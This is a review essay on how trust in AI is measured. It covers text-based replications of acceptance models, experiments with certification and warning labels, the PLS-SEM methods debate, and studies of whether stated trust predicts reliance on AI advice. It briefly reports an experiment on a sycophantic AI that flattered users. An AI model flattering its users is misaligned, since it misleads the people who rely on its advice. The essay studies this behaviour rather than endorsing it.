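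After the researchers dropped four items that fit more than one group, the rest fell into three groups, usefulness, ease of use and intention, as Davis's did with real respondents. Usefulness then "predicted" intention with a coefficient of 0.81 in the business articles and 0.73 in the newspapers. In both, the model explained 53% of the variance in intention, as much as the best of the eight models that Venkatesh and colleagues compared on real employees.

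Gefen and Larsen's next test was harder. They took a 2003 survey about buying books and CDs online, for which they had the real correlations, and ran the same model on the respondents' answers and on the two collections of text:

| | Real respondents | Business articles | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use → usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Usefulness → intention | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
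| Ease of use → intention | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Variance in intention explained | 67% | 2% | 0% |

Language alone reproduced the link from ease of use to usefulness almost perfectly, but almost none of the links to intention. This is encouraging for the use of questionnaires to learn what people intend to do. The result also depends on the items, since the articles yielded a strong link to intention in the earlier test.

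Gefen and Larsen concluded that survey responses fit the model significantly better than text does. They fixed the links between items and constructs in the survey data at the values from the articles, then checked how much the fit worsened. With the newspaper values, the misfit statistic (chi-squared) rose sharply, from 62.82 to 138.32. With the business values, they report a significant rise of 67.21, but the printed totals, 62.82 and 71.11, differ by only 8.29, which would not be significant. One of those figures must be a misprint. Better evidence that the respondents added something is that the text-based model had almost no paths to intention.

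Gefen and Larsen don't regard their result as an attack on TAM, and they credit Davis with choosing his wording carefully. Journalists may also write about ease and usefulness together partly because easy tools often are more useful. But if a researcher could have predicted a correlation from old newspapers, finding it in a survey adds little support for a theory about this particular technology.

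### Trust and distrust without any people

*Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language* (Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen, 2020) applied the method to trust. It measured how close 15 questionnaire items about an online shop lay to one another in a space built from three psychology textbooks. In the paper's model, familiarity with the shop leads to trust and distrust, and all three lead to intended use.

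The model explained 97% of the variance in intended use, and the path from trust to use was 0.52. Its comparative fit index was .985, higher than the .952 that the Trust in Automation Scale's two-factor model reached with real people. The software treated the sample size as 400, which was roughly the number of dimensions in the space, not a number of respondents. Distrust also increased use in this model, because the technique detects whether two sentences are related but not whether they contradict each other. A model can therefore fit well even when one of its paths makes no sense.

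Some of the closeness came from repeated wording. The trust items all open with the same 14 words about past experience with the shop and differ only in the ending. The statements that the shop is honest and that it is predictable had a closeness of 1.00. Acceptance surveys of AI repeat wording in a similar way, and Pitts and Motamedi's trust items share much of theirs even with the intention item.

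The textbook model is relevant to whether trust and distrust need separate scores. When Gefen and colleagues merged the two, the model fit far worse, and they took this as a sign that the distinction is real and preserved in language. But the two groups of items separated without any respondents, so a similar split in a survey can't by itself prove that people hold two separate attitudes.

### Ninety-seven bank employees

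Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026) run into these problems in *Trust in AI Revisited*. They open by calling trust a prerequisite for companies' adoption of AI, then report a survey of 97 employees of a large Swiss bank about ChatGPT. The path coefficient from trust to intention to use was 0.397, and trust explained 15.7% of the variance in intention. Because trust was the only predictor of intention in the model, the coefficient is just the correlation between the two scores. The model also includes propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust technology, but gives it no direct path to intention. Someone who is keen on technology may both trust ChatGPT and plan to use it, and in this model that link would count entirely as an effect of trust.

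The bank study repeats *Propensity Matters* (Karg, Ritz and Asprion, 2025), which surveyed 105 people, nearly all of them students. The original model fitted the students' data badly, with a comparative fit index of .667. The researchers then added three paths, one at a time, choosing those that made sense and most improved the fit, until the index reached 1.0. A model adjusted to one sample will partly fit chance patterns in it, so testing the model on a new sample was the right check. On the bank's data the index fell to .944, and another measure, of misfit, was .154, nearly twice the usual limit of .08. The link from trust to intention held up, at 0.397 compared with 0.328 for the students.

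In the student data, the strongest predictor of trust was how well people thought ChatGPT performed. This link was not significant among bank employees, and Karg and colleagues suggest that the bank employees had less chance to judge the system at work. But the plausible range for the link in the bank sample is −0.03 to 0.48, which includes the students' 0.377. With 97 people, the study can't show whether bank employees differ from students in this respect.

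The bank's employees did not use ChatGPT for work because the bank restricted or forbade it and had its own AI tools. However much they trusted ChatGPT, this rule would have stopped them, so a manager who wanted them to use it would have to change the rule first.

### Randomising the label

An experiment can show which way cause and effect run by assigning the supposed cause at random. If a coin toss decides which participants see a certificate on an AI system, neither their trust nor their good nature can affect who sees it. Any consistent difference in trust between the groups must then come from the certificate.

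Certification labels are an obvious thing to test because laws like the EU's AI Act rely on them. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a sample of 302 that matched the Swiss census. Labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance. That would limit a label's value on an AI that reads medical scans, since patients mostly need to know how many tumours it misses.

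Later results are mixed. Almeida, Glaum and Scott (2026) report in *Beyond Black Boxes* that certification labels increase adoption through trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally left trust in an AI system unchanged, though it rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Laux and colleagues feared this pattern under the AI Act. But unless trust in the institution is also randomly assigned, the earlier problem returns, because people who trust certifiers may be more inclined to trust things in general.

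Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing part of an inheritance through an online bank. Their adviser was either an automated system with no guarantee, one certified by a reliable agency, one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their investment preferences, or a certified human. The guarantees made almost no difference to trust or to the sum invested, though they affected how well people thought they understood the adviser. Learning afterwards that the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust substantially. One explanation that Tausch and colleagues discuss is that once a system seems trustworthy enough, a label adds nothing. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the guarantee.

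Labels can lower trust as well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery reduced moral trust in the AI by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A notice that disclosed only that the system was AI had no detectable effect.

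This test was too weak to show that trust has no effect on reliance. Suppose trust affects reliance with a coefficient of 0.4, about the size of the path from trust to intention in the bank study. A fall of 0.18 in trust should then reduce reliance by only 0.07 standard deviations. With about 650 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.11, so the study could easily miss an effect that small. The finding still matters to a regulator considering warning labels, because a warning that barely changes trust will change behaviour even less if it works only through trust.

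Experiments on labels also leave open whether trust causes use. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a label, but not who trusts the system. Suppose doctors use AI scan readers more, and report trusting them more, when the readers are labelled as certified. The doctors may use them because they trust them, or because the hospital's lawyers have stopped objecting. The experiment shows that the label increases use, but showing that it does so through trust requires ruling out other explanations.

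Regulation is harder to test in a randomised experiment than a label is. Researchers can tell half of their participants that a public inspector has approved a system, but this tests the effect of the announcement, not of the inspection. This matters because most respondents in the Melbourne and KPMG study did not know of any AI law in their country. A government could test inspections themselves by introducing them at hospitals in a random order and comparing the inspected hospitals with those still waiting.

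### What acceptance studies can still do

TAM's defenders have tested some of these objections, including the worry that questionnaires inflate correlations by grouping similar items, so that one answer carries over to the next. Davis and Venkatesh (1996), in *A critical assessment of potential measurement biases in the technology acceptance model*, compared grouped with mixed items in three experiments with 708 people. The order made no significant difference to the scales' reliability or validity or to the paths between them, and mixing the items confused and annoyed people. This answers the worry about order, but not the worry that respondents tend to agree with items wherever they appear.

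Venkatesh and colleagues' repeated surveys also give them a better claim about what came first than a one-off questionnaire would.

The best defence of acceptance studies is that trust can predict use even if it doesn't cause it. A health ministry that wants to know which hospitals will leave their AI scan readers switched off can use trust scores if those scores correlate with use. But Sharma and colleagues' figures suggest that such forecasts will be less accurate than published studies imply. People's answering habits link one questionnaire score to another, but there is no obvious reason those habits would affect whether people switch on a machine.

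To test whether raising trust increases use, a ministry would have to try several measures that should affect trust by different amounts. It could randomly assign some hospitals to receive an independent audit of the scan reader, others a demonstration on their own old scans, and others nothing. Doctors would answer a short trust questionnaire after a month, and the software's records would show use over the next six months. If the measures work by raising trust, use should rise in proportion to trust. If audits raise trust by 0.3 standard deviations without changing use, while demonstrations raise trust by 0.1 and use by 0.3, something other than trust is leading doctors to use the software.

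A registered German trial, *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)*, uses part of this design. It combines positive information about what AI can do with a statement about whether its use is allowed, tests whether they raise adoption, and measures trust in AI. Varying the statement is useful because the Swiss bank's employees lacked permission.

A ministry that only wants doctors to use its AI scan readers might not need to know why a measure works. If audits increase use, it can pay for more audits. Only if it plans to raise trust more cheaply, such as through an advertising campaign, and expects use to follow does it need to know whether the audits work by increasing trust.

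## What PLS-SEM does to the results

Even if an acceptance study had cause and effect the right way round, its path coefficients would depend on how software turned people's answers into scores. Many such studies, including Pitts and Motamedi's survey of students, use PLS-SEM, which fits regressions to weighted averages of the questionnaire items. Methodologists have argued about it for more than a decade. Critics think it makes weak questionnaires look sound and rarely improves on a plain average of the items. Defenders think the critics test it under conditions that real studies don't meet. But both sides agree on several faults, and those matter most to anyone reading an AI-acceptance paper to inform policy.

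### From answers to path coefficients

Evermann and Rönkkö (2023), in *Recent Developments in PLS*, set out how the software chooses the weights. For a survey that asks radiologists about trust in their AI scan reader, its usefulness and their intention to use it, the steps are:

1. Put all the items on a common scale and give the items in each set equal weights.
2. Add up the weighted items to make a composite, so that each radiologist has one number for trust, one for usefulness and one for intention.
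3. For each composite, combine its neighbours, meaning the composites that an arrow in the model connects it to.
4. Replace each item's weight with its correlation with those combined neighbours. A trust item that goes closely with usefulness and intention gains weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing.
6. Regress each composite on the composites that point to it. The results are the path coefficients.
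7. Draw a new sample of the same size from the radiologists, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and run everything again. After several thousand repeats of this "bootstrap", the middle 95% of the coefficients gives a confidence interval.

(Step 4 describes Mode A, the usual setting for attitude scales. Mode B regresses the composite on all its items at once.)

*Marketing or methodology?* (Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two scales of three items each, which could be trust and intention. At first, every trust item correlates at 0.147 with every intention item, so all the weights stay equal. The paper then raises the correlation between the first items of the two scales to 0.247 and lowers the one between the second items to 0.047. In the first round, each trust item's new weight is proportional to the sum of its correlations with the three intention items,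 which is 0.541 for the first item, 0.341 for the second and 0.441 for the third. The weights settle at 0.51, 0.32 and 0.40, instead of 0.41 each, and the correlation between the composites rises from 0.223 to 0.236, or by 6%.

The first item gained weight because it correlated strongly with an intention item, but that does not necessarily make it a better measure of trust. A trust item worded like a statement of intention, such as "I would follow the scan reader's advice", will tend to gain weight for the same reason.

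### Noise in the composite

A factor model treats trust as the source of the answers and keeps error separate. PLS-SEM instead makes trust out of the answers:

trust score = w₁ × item 1 + w₂ × item 2 + w₃ × item 3

Any error in the answers goes into the score. This usually weakens the correlation between two scores, and in a regression with several predictors it can even reverse the sign of an effect. In *Why researchers should be cautious about using PLS-SEM*, Henseler, Schuberth and colleagues (2025) built a data set of 100 buyers with known effects. Trust raised the intention to buy again (0.81), and so did a marketing tactic (0.15), but buyers who had encountered the tactic trusted the seller much less (a correlation of −0.76). When PLS-SEM measured trust with only two survey items, it understated the effect of trust by 38% and gave the tactic a negative effect.

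The noisy trust score accounted for only part of the difference in trust, so the rest appeared to be a harmful effect of the tactic. A health ministry could make the same mistake when evaluating a training course offered mainly to doctors who distrust the scan reader. The course might help a little and still appear to do harm. Changing the weights would not help, because a plain average of the two items would contain much the same noise. Henseler and colleagues got the right answer with a method that corrects for measurement error.

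### Why a weak scale can pass

PLS-SEM papers usually defend their scales with two statistics, both of which depend on the items' loadings. Average variance extracted (AVE) is the average of the squared loadings, and researchers want at least 0.50. Composite reliability (CR) should be at least 0.70:

CR = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²)]

Take three trust items that all correlate with one another at 0.40, which is a modest level of agreement.

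| | Factor model | PLS-SEM | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of each item | 0.63 | 0.77 | |
| AVE | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| CR | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The same answers fail both tests under a factor model and pass both under PLS-SEM. The three items correlate with each other at 0.40. The factor model gives each item a loading of 0.63, because 0.63 × 0.63 is 0.40. In PLS-SEM, an item's loading is its correlation with a composite that includes the item itself. Each item has a correlation of 1 with itself and 0.40 with each of the other two, for a total of 1.8. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the sum of the three items, 2.32, gives a loading of 0.77.

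If k items all correlate at r, the PLS-SEM figure is

AVE = r + (1 − r)/k

The second term is the inflation, which shrinks as a scale gets longer and is large for the short scales that AI-acceptance studies tend to use. Three items pass the 0.50 test if they correlate at 0.25 or more, and two items pass with any positive correlation. Three uncorrelated items still get a CR of 0.60. Henseler and colleagues show that PLS-SEM hardly ever produces a CR below 0.60, the level below which researchers following the standard guidelines would conclude that their items lack consistency.

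### Telling one scale from another

Trust items should also measure something other than usefulness or intention. Researchers call this discriminant validity. The older test compares a scale's AVE with its squared correlation with each other composite, and the scale passes if its AVE is higher. The newer one is the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT):

HTMT = average correlation between items of different scales / √(average correlation within scale 1 × average correlation within scale 2)

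A ratio near 1 means that trust items correlate with usefulness items about as strongly as they correlate with one another. The usual limit is 0.85, or 0.90 for closely related concepts.

Suppose the survey also has three usefulness items that, like the three trust items above, correlate with one another at 0.40, and that each trust item correlates at 0.36 with each usefulness item. The HTMT is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90, so the radiologists barely distinguish between trusting the scan reader and finding it useful. However, the two composites correlate at only 0.60. The square of that correlation is 0.36, well below the inflated AVE of 0.60, so the two scales pass the older test.

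HTMT estimates the correlation between two factors. Jörg Henseler proposed it in 2015 with Christian Ringle and Marko Sarstedt, who are now among his main opponents. He and his current colleagues object to how PLS-SEM users interpret it. In an example where the scores were composites correlated at 0.70, HTMT gave 0.93.

### What the critics found in real data

Rönkkö and colleagues compared PLS-SEM with plain averages on three public data sets, one of them from a study of technology acceptance, and found the two kinds of score almost identical. In a customer satisfaction survey, every PLS composite correlated with the plain average of the same items at 0.997 or higher, except for loyalty, at 0.93. The loyalty scale contained an item that correlated only weakly with the other two, and removing it raised the figure to 0.99. In the other two data sets, no correlation fell below 0.99. This evidence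 suggests that most of the iterations in steps 2 to 5 are unnecessary but harmless.

The critics also describe two situations in which the weights distort the results. The first is a small sample with weakly related scales. With 100 respondents, a sample correlation typically differs from its true value by about 0.10, and the algorithm gives extra weight to items whose chance errors make the relationship look stronger. In 1,000 simulated samples of that size, PLS-SEM pushed weak correlations away from zero, and the results formed a small second peak on the negative side. Plain averages of the items don't have this problem.

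The second is a cross-loading, where an item belongs partly to another scale. The team took a survey about a company's reputation and mixed some customer loyalty into one of the items on how likeable the company was. The path from likeability to loyalty rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with PLS-SEM and from 0.33 to 0.54 with equal weights. So the contaminated item caused most of the increase, and PLS-SEM added to it by raising the item's weight. Acceptance surveys are prone to this fault because their trust and intention items share so much wording.

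In their most awkward result for published papers, the critics randomly assigned the same survey's ten items to the scales ten times, so that a "competence" scale might contain a question about loyalty. AVE and CR never fell below their cut-offs. The older test of discriminant validity detected a problem in about half of the ten models.

The inflation formula explains much of this. Most questions about one company correlate moderately, and a moderate correlation is enough for a three-item scale to pass. For such a scale, a PLS-SEM AVE of about 0.67 corresponds to a factor-model AVE of 0.50. By that rough standard, 23 of the 30 scrambled scales fail, including at least two in every model. Three of the seven that pass have values so close to those of an original scale that the scrambling had probably recreated that scale by chance.

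### The defence

Hair, Sarstedt and colleagues (2024) reply in *Going beyond the untold facts in PLS–SEM and moving forward* that no careful researcher still relies on AVE, CR and the older test alone. They ran all 8,400 possible ways of assigning the ten items. HTMT exceeded 0.90 for at least one pair of scales in 99.0% of them, and Cronbach's alpha fell below 0.70 for at least one scale in 86.7%. This is a good answer to the critics' argument from random models, provided that a paper reports HTMT. It also supports part of the critics' case, since neither statistic uses PLS-SEM's output.

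In one model, Rönkkö and colleagues merged the likeability items into the competence scale. Hair and colleagues concede that the reliability and validity statistics raise no concern about this model either. They turn to a separate test of whether a scale measures one thing, and admit that existing PLS-SEM guidelines, including their own, don't emphasise such tests. They add that no sensible researcher would merge those two scales. That may be true of competence and likeability, but researchers who study trust in AI do put statements about a system and statements about its developers into one questionnaire, and nothing about the wording would stop someone from averaging them.

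On weak correlations, Hair and colleagues reran one of the critics' demonstrations, in which dice rolls stood in for a scale unrelated to the others. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average path to the dice was close to zero, and the bootstrap wrongly declared an effect about 5% of the time, as it should. The near-zero average doesn't rule out exaggerated estimates, because estimates that are too large in both directions also average out to zero. The 5% error rate is more reassuring, at least for a reader who only wants to know whether there is an effect, but estimates of a weak effect's size may still be exaggerated.

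Hair and colleagues call a scale unrelated to its neighbours an extreme case that theory would normally rule out. Evermann and Rönkkö accept that the algorithm needs related scales, but point out that researchers often use it when they don't know whether an effect exists. For AI acceptance, Hair and colleagues probably have the stronger argument. Trust, usefulness and intention nearly always correlate well above zero in these surveys, partly because of common method variance, so the weights should be fairly stable and overlap between the scales is the bigger worry.

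The defenders also think weights protect a study from bad items. When they added three columns of random numbers to a satisfaction scale, the path from satisfaction to loyalty stayed at 0.49 with PLS-SEM but fell to 0.13 with equal weights. Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already discussed a similar case in *Rejoinder*, a reply to a different defender. Anyone who checks the items would throw out the bad ones. In their example, one item has a reliability of 0.81 and two have 0.16, and the best possible weighting of all three reaches 0.823, hardly better than the good item alone.

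### Is trust a factor at all?

In *PLS-SEM and reflective constructs*, Guenther, Guenther and colleagues reject the assumption behind much of the criticism, that a scale whose items reflect an underlying attitude must follow a factor model. They distinguish the theory that trust shapes people's answers from the statistical model, which is always an approximation. They also cite research suggesting that people build an attitude on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A radiologist who has never thought about whether she trusts her scan reader may base her answer on a tumour it missed last week and a colleague's praise for it. If so, she may have no fixed level of trust for a factor model to measure.

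Defenders of PLS-SEM argue that it is the safer choice when nobody knows whether a factor model or a composite model is right. In one simulation study they cite, using a factor method on composite data produced up to 11 times as much bias as using PLS-SEM on factor data. A later study found a ratio of nearly two for path coefficients. These ratios depend on how the simulations were set up, and the gap between them suggests that the setup has a large effect.

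It seems fair to doubt that trust in AI is a tidy factor, but PLS-SEM papers that make this argument seldom address a problem it creates. Researchers developed AVE, CR and HTMT to judge factor models. As Henseler and colleagues point out, if trust is only a weighted sum of answers, it is unclear what it would mean for the sum to capture 74% of the items' variance "due to trust". Guenther and colleagues reply that using the criteria with composites doesn't make the results invalid, but they don't say what a failed test would then show, which readers of these papers need to know.

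Their argument is stronger when they ask how much the inflation matters. They collected 1,825 AVE values from 239 marketing articles and found an average of 0.722. Assuming that PLS-SEM inflates loadings by 0.05, they raised the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.573, and 87% of the scales still passed. That correction looks too small, because the formula above gives an equivalent cut-off of about 0.63 for a scale of 3.85 items, the average length in their sample. A scale with the average AVE would still pass comfortably. The literature is probably not full of very poor scales, though journals mostly publish the ones that passed, which raises the average.

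### Prediction and the consistent version

Defenders of PLS-SEM often say that bias in the coefficients matters less because the aim is to predict. To rely on this defense, researchers have to test prediction by estimating the model on some respondents and seeing how well it forecasts the answers of others. *When to Use PLS-SEM (and When Not)*, guidance from the maker of SmartPLS, the most widely used PLS-SEM program, warns against inferring predictive power from explained variance or significant paths. A paper that uses SmartPLS and calls its model predictive because it explains 71% of the variance in intention goes against this guidance.

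For researchers who do believe in a factor, Henseler and the econometrician Theo Dijkstra developed consistent PLS, which corrects for the noise in the composites:

corrected correlation = composite correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The trust and usefulness scales correlated at 0.60 and each had a reliability of 0.67, so the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.67 = 0.90, the same as the HTMT.

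*Consistent Partial Least Squares Structural Equation Modeling Using SmartPLS* (Cheah, Sarstedt and colleagues, 2026), a guide written by defenders of PLS-SEM, states that the standard method overstates loadings and understates paths when the data follow a factor model. It also compares five methods, including plain averages, on the same artificial survey of 400 employees. The methods gave broadly similar paths and the same main conclusions. That is reassuring, but the data came from a simulation that met the assumptions of a factor model, and real surveys are messier.

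The correction has drawbacks. Cheah and colleagues note that the usual tests of prediction don't readily apply to consistent PLS, so a study that uses it can't rely as much on prediction as a reason for choosing PLS-SEM. Evermann and Rönkkö recommend consistent PLS for factor models but cite evidence that it overestimates small correlations, underestimates large ones and has less power to detect effects than other methods that correct for noise. They also cite an argument that correcting plain averages with Cronbach's alpha works about as well.

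Ringle co-wrote all three of the defenders' papers, and he declares a financial interest in SmartPLS in the one on consistent PLS. The critics have stakes too, since Henseler helped invent the consistent version that his example favours. Most of the claims on both sides come with data or simulations that others can rerun, so readers can give this evidence more weight than the motives.

### What the two sides agree on

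Both sides agree that PLS-SEM builds composites, and that its loadings are too high if the data follow a factor model. They agree that CR overstates reliability, and that AVE and CR can't validate a questionnaire by themselves. They also accept that cross-loadings distort path estimates, that a small sample is no reason to choose the method, and that significance tests should use the bootstrap. Hair and colleagues withdraw an old argument for PLS-SEM, which some of them had once repeated, that it finds the weights that explain the most variance.

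They still disagree about whether attitudes behave like factors, whether the weights are ever worth using, and how often real studies contain scales weak enough to cause problems. They also disagree about the founding studies of acceptance research. Evermann and Rönkkö list ten influential theories whose founding studies used PLS-SEM, with samples from 52 to 929. One is UTAUT, the model behind many AI surveys. Evermann and Rönkkö think the method's early popularity casts doubt on those founding studies, though they grant that later replications with other methods may have restored some confidence. Hair and colleagues cite UTAUT as a success for PLS-SEM.

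The open disputes make little difference to someone deciding whether to believe a table of results. For scales with strong items and a few hundred respondents, the methods mostly give similar path estimates. The agreed faults are more serious because they affect the statistics that authors present as proof that they measured trust.

### Reading a trust table from 2026

A typical AI-acceptance paper from 2026 might measure trust with three items and report a CR of 0.90 and an AVE of 0.74, both well above their cut-offs. Suppose it also reports a path of 0.28 from trust to the intention to use AI and a path of 0.50 from usefulness to the same intention.

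An AVE of 0.74 from three items implies an average correlation of about 0.61 between them. In a factor model the AVE would be about 0.61 and the CR about 0.82, so the scale would still pass without the inflation. A policy reader can conclude that people answered the three trust questions in much the same way, but not that the questions measured trust, because consistent answers don't make a scale valid. In the reputation survey, a group of items that Rönkkö and colleagues had assembled at random reached a CR of 0.87.

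The comparison between the two paths is less safe. The table would produce 0.28 for trust and 0.50 for usefulness if the trust composite correlated at 0.55 with both usefulness and intention, and usefulness correlated with intention at 0.65. If all three scales have a reliability of 0.82, correcting for the noise changes the paths to 0.25 and 0.62. Usefulness then looks two and a half times as important as trust, up from less than twice. A minister splitting a budget between better software and a campaign to build trust would get a different answer from the same survey. Both answers would also assume that the arrows in the model point the right way.

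The table does support the modest claim that respondents who gave high ratings on these three items also tended to say they intended to use AI, whatever they thought of its usefulness.

### Five checks on a PLS-SEM paper

1. Undo the inflation. Multiply the AVE by the number of items, subtract 1, and divide by the number of items minus 1. The result is roughly the average correlation between the items. If it is below 0.50, the scale would probably fail the AVE test in a factor model. Cronbach's alpha, which doesn't use the loadings, is a useful second opinion.
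2. Read the trust items next to the usefulness and intention items. If they could swap places without anyone noticing, the path between them means little. The paper should report HTMT with a confidence interval whose upper end is below 0.85 or 0.90, and ideally a factor analysis of all the items together, which may catch two ideas that the authors merged into one scale.
3. Look for the same model estimated another way, with plain averages and with a method that corrects for noise. SmartPLS offers both, so the extra work is small. A trust path that shrinks to nothing or changes sign under another method is not something to build a policy on.
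4. Check the sample size and the bootstrap interval of any path that the conclusions rely on. With about 100 respondents, a weak path may be mostly chance, above all in a small model where a scale connects to only one other. SmartPLS itself says that a small sample isn't a sufficient reason to use PLS-SEM.
5. If the authors claim to predict the use of AI, find out whether they tested the model on people it had not seen, and what it predicted. A forecast of how strangers will answer "I intend to use AI" is not yet a forecast of use.

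## Whether stated trust predicts what people do

Most of the evidence so far measures what people intend to do. Responses to McGrath and colleagues' three statements predict whether people intend to follow an AI system, and Pitts and Motamedi asked students whether they planned to use a chatbot. But a hospital needs to know what its radiologists will do with an AI system's reading of a scan. Since the early 1990s, human-factors researchers have compared attitudes with behaviour by asking people how much they trust a machine and recording how often they use it or take its advice.

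### Twenty-five correlations

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed these comparisons in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), opens with an earlier version of the review and includes a table of the individual results.

Patton searched Google Scholar and the main human-factors journal and conference, and kept papers with both a trust questionnaire and a direct record of behaviour, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with it. Her table has 25 correlations between trust and reliance, from papers published between 1992 and 2022, so none involves today's chatbots.

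The average correlation between stated trust and reliance was 0.15, so trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in reliance. Suppose a hospital splits 200 radiologists into a more trusting half and a less trusting half. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, about 55 of the 100 more trusting doctors would also be among the 100 who rely most on the AI scan reader, compared with 50 if trust predicted nothing.

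The 25 correlations average 0.13 in Patton's discussion, or about 0.16 when weighted by number of participants, but their spread matters more than the exact average. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are below zero. Some of that variation is chance, since the 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people, and another six-person experiment in the same paper produced −0.16. But the results also vary among larger samples. Three correlations from groups of 120 people range from 0.17 to 0.44, while four from a group of 98 range from −0.22 to 0.20.

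Part of the explanation may be that people compare the machine with themselves. In three experiments of her own, Patton had participants manage a simulated warehouse or look for hostile ships. They could hand work over to automation, and used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. Two radiologists who both rate their trust in an AI scan reader at 5 out of 7 may therefore use it differently if one rates her confidence in her own readings at 6 and the other at 3. A trust survey misses this difference unless it also asks people how well they would do alone.

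Trust seems to correlate more strongly with monitoring, meaning how much people check on the machine, than with reliance. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and eye movements towards the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the evidence is thin, because the figure averages three correlations from two papers, one with 35 participants and one with six. It also leaves out a study in which people who trusted the system more clicked more often to see extra information. With that study included, the average is −0.14.

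### Whether noise hides a stronger link

Random error weakens correlations, so the true correlation between stated trust and reliance may be higher than 0.15. The correction that consistent PLS applies to its composites can estimate how much higher, using the reliability of each measure, which is the share of its variation that isn't noise. Trust scales often reach 0.9. Behaviour is noisier, because a doctor who accepts six disputed readings out of ten this week may accept eight next week without having changed her habits. If the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.15 / √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.20, and trust would account for 4% of the variance in reliance.

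Assuming a reliability of 0.6 is not especially generous. Suppose radiologists accept half of all disputed readings on average, and their underlying rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Watching each doctor settle 15 disputed readings would then give a reliability of about 0.6. The true correlation could be as high as 0.5 only if the reliability were about 0.1, roughly what one decision per doctor would give. Patton defines reliance as how often people use a machine, and measuring that takes repeated decisions. Noise probably hides only a little of the link between trust and reliance in her studies.

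### When the machine gets better

The better argument for trust surveys comes from experiments in which researchers change the machine's accuracy. Patton and Wickens reviewed these experiments separately and found that trust and reliance both rise with accuracy, though trust rises twice as fast.

Trust and reliance can rise together and still be almost unrelated across people. Suppose one doctor, Anna, rates her trust in the scan-reading software at 60 out of 100 and accepts 60% of the readings she disagrees with. Another doctor, Ben, rates his trust at only 40 but accepts 70%, perhaps because he is less confident in his own judgment. After an update makes the software more accurate, Anna's trust rises to 80 and her acceptance to 70%, while Ben's trust rises to 60 and his acceptance to 80%. A comparison of the two versions would show trust and reliance rising together, but with both versions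 Anna trusts the software more than Ben does and accepts fewer of the readings she disagrees with.

As with certification labels, the update may have changed trust and behaviour separately. Patton cites a few studies with statistical models in which accuracy affects trust and trust affects reliance, but she doesn't think they allow strong conclusions about how trust and reliance are related.

Trust and reliance don't always change together when accuracy changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people identified colours with the help of an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's behaviour changed with the aid's accuracy, but trust did not differ between the groups at any point.

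Trust can also change more than behaviour does. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI and trust. Only one, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors. After the errors, people's trust fell more than their reliance did. A hospital that tracked only trust would have missed the change in behaviour in Holland's experiment and overestimated it in Klingbeil's.

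### Recent studies of AI advice

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, provide one of the few direct comparisons of trust scales as predictors of behaviour. They tested their new scale on 385 British adults. Each person read a description of someone's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home. They then saw advice from an AI model and chose again. For 146 people the advice differed from their first choice, so they had a chance to switch to it. Afterwards everyone filled in three trust scales, which predicted switching to very different degrees:

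| Scale | What it asks about | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scale, trust items | This piece of health advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Trust in Automation Scale | The system | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Propensity to Trust | Technology in general | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The correlation gets stronger as the questions get closer to the decision. Ajzen and Fishbein made the same point about attitudes in general in the 1970s. This is a problem for national polls, because a poll that asks people how much they trust AI is most like the bottom row, where trust accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

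The difference between the top two rows, 0.35 and 0.24, is less clear. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09, assuming the two scales were as closely related among these 146 people as in the whole sample, so the new scale's advantage could be chance.

The design also distorts the figures in both directions. People rated their trust after their final choice, and someone who has just taken the AI's advice has a reason to say she feels comfortable following it. But each person made only one decision, which is a very noisy measure of general readiness to take advice, so the link between stated trust and that readiness may be stronger than 0.35.

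Other experiments with AI give figures in the same range. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people considered eight fact-checks by an AI system and decided each time whether to use its verdict or do more research. Their trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the verdict, but again they rated their trust after the task. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* studied dermatologists, whose situation is closer to the radiologist's. Their trust accounted for 5.8% of the variance in how far they moved towards an AI's advice, which is a correlation of about 0.24. The more trusting doctors were better at correcting their own errors when the advice was right, but worse at keeping their correct judgements when it was wrong.

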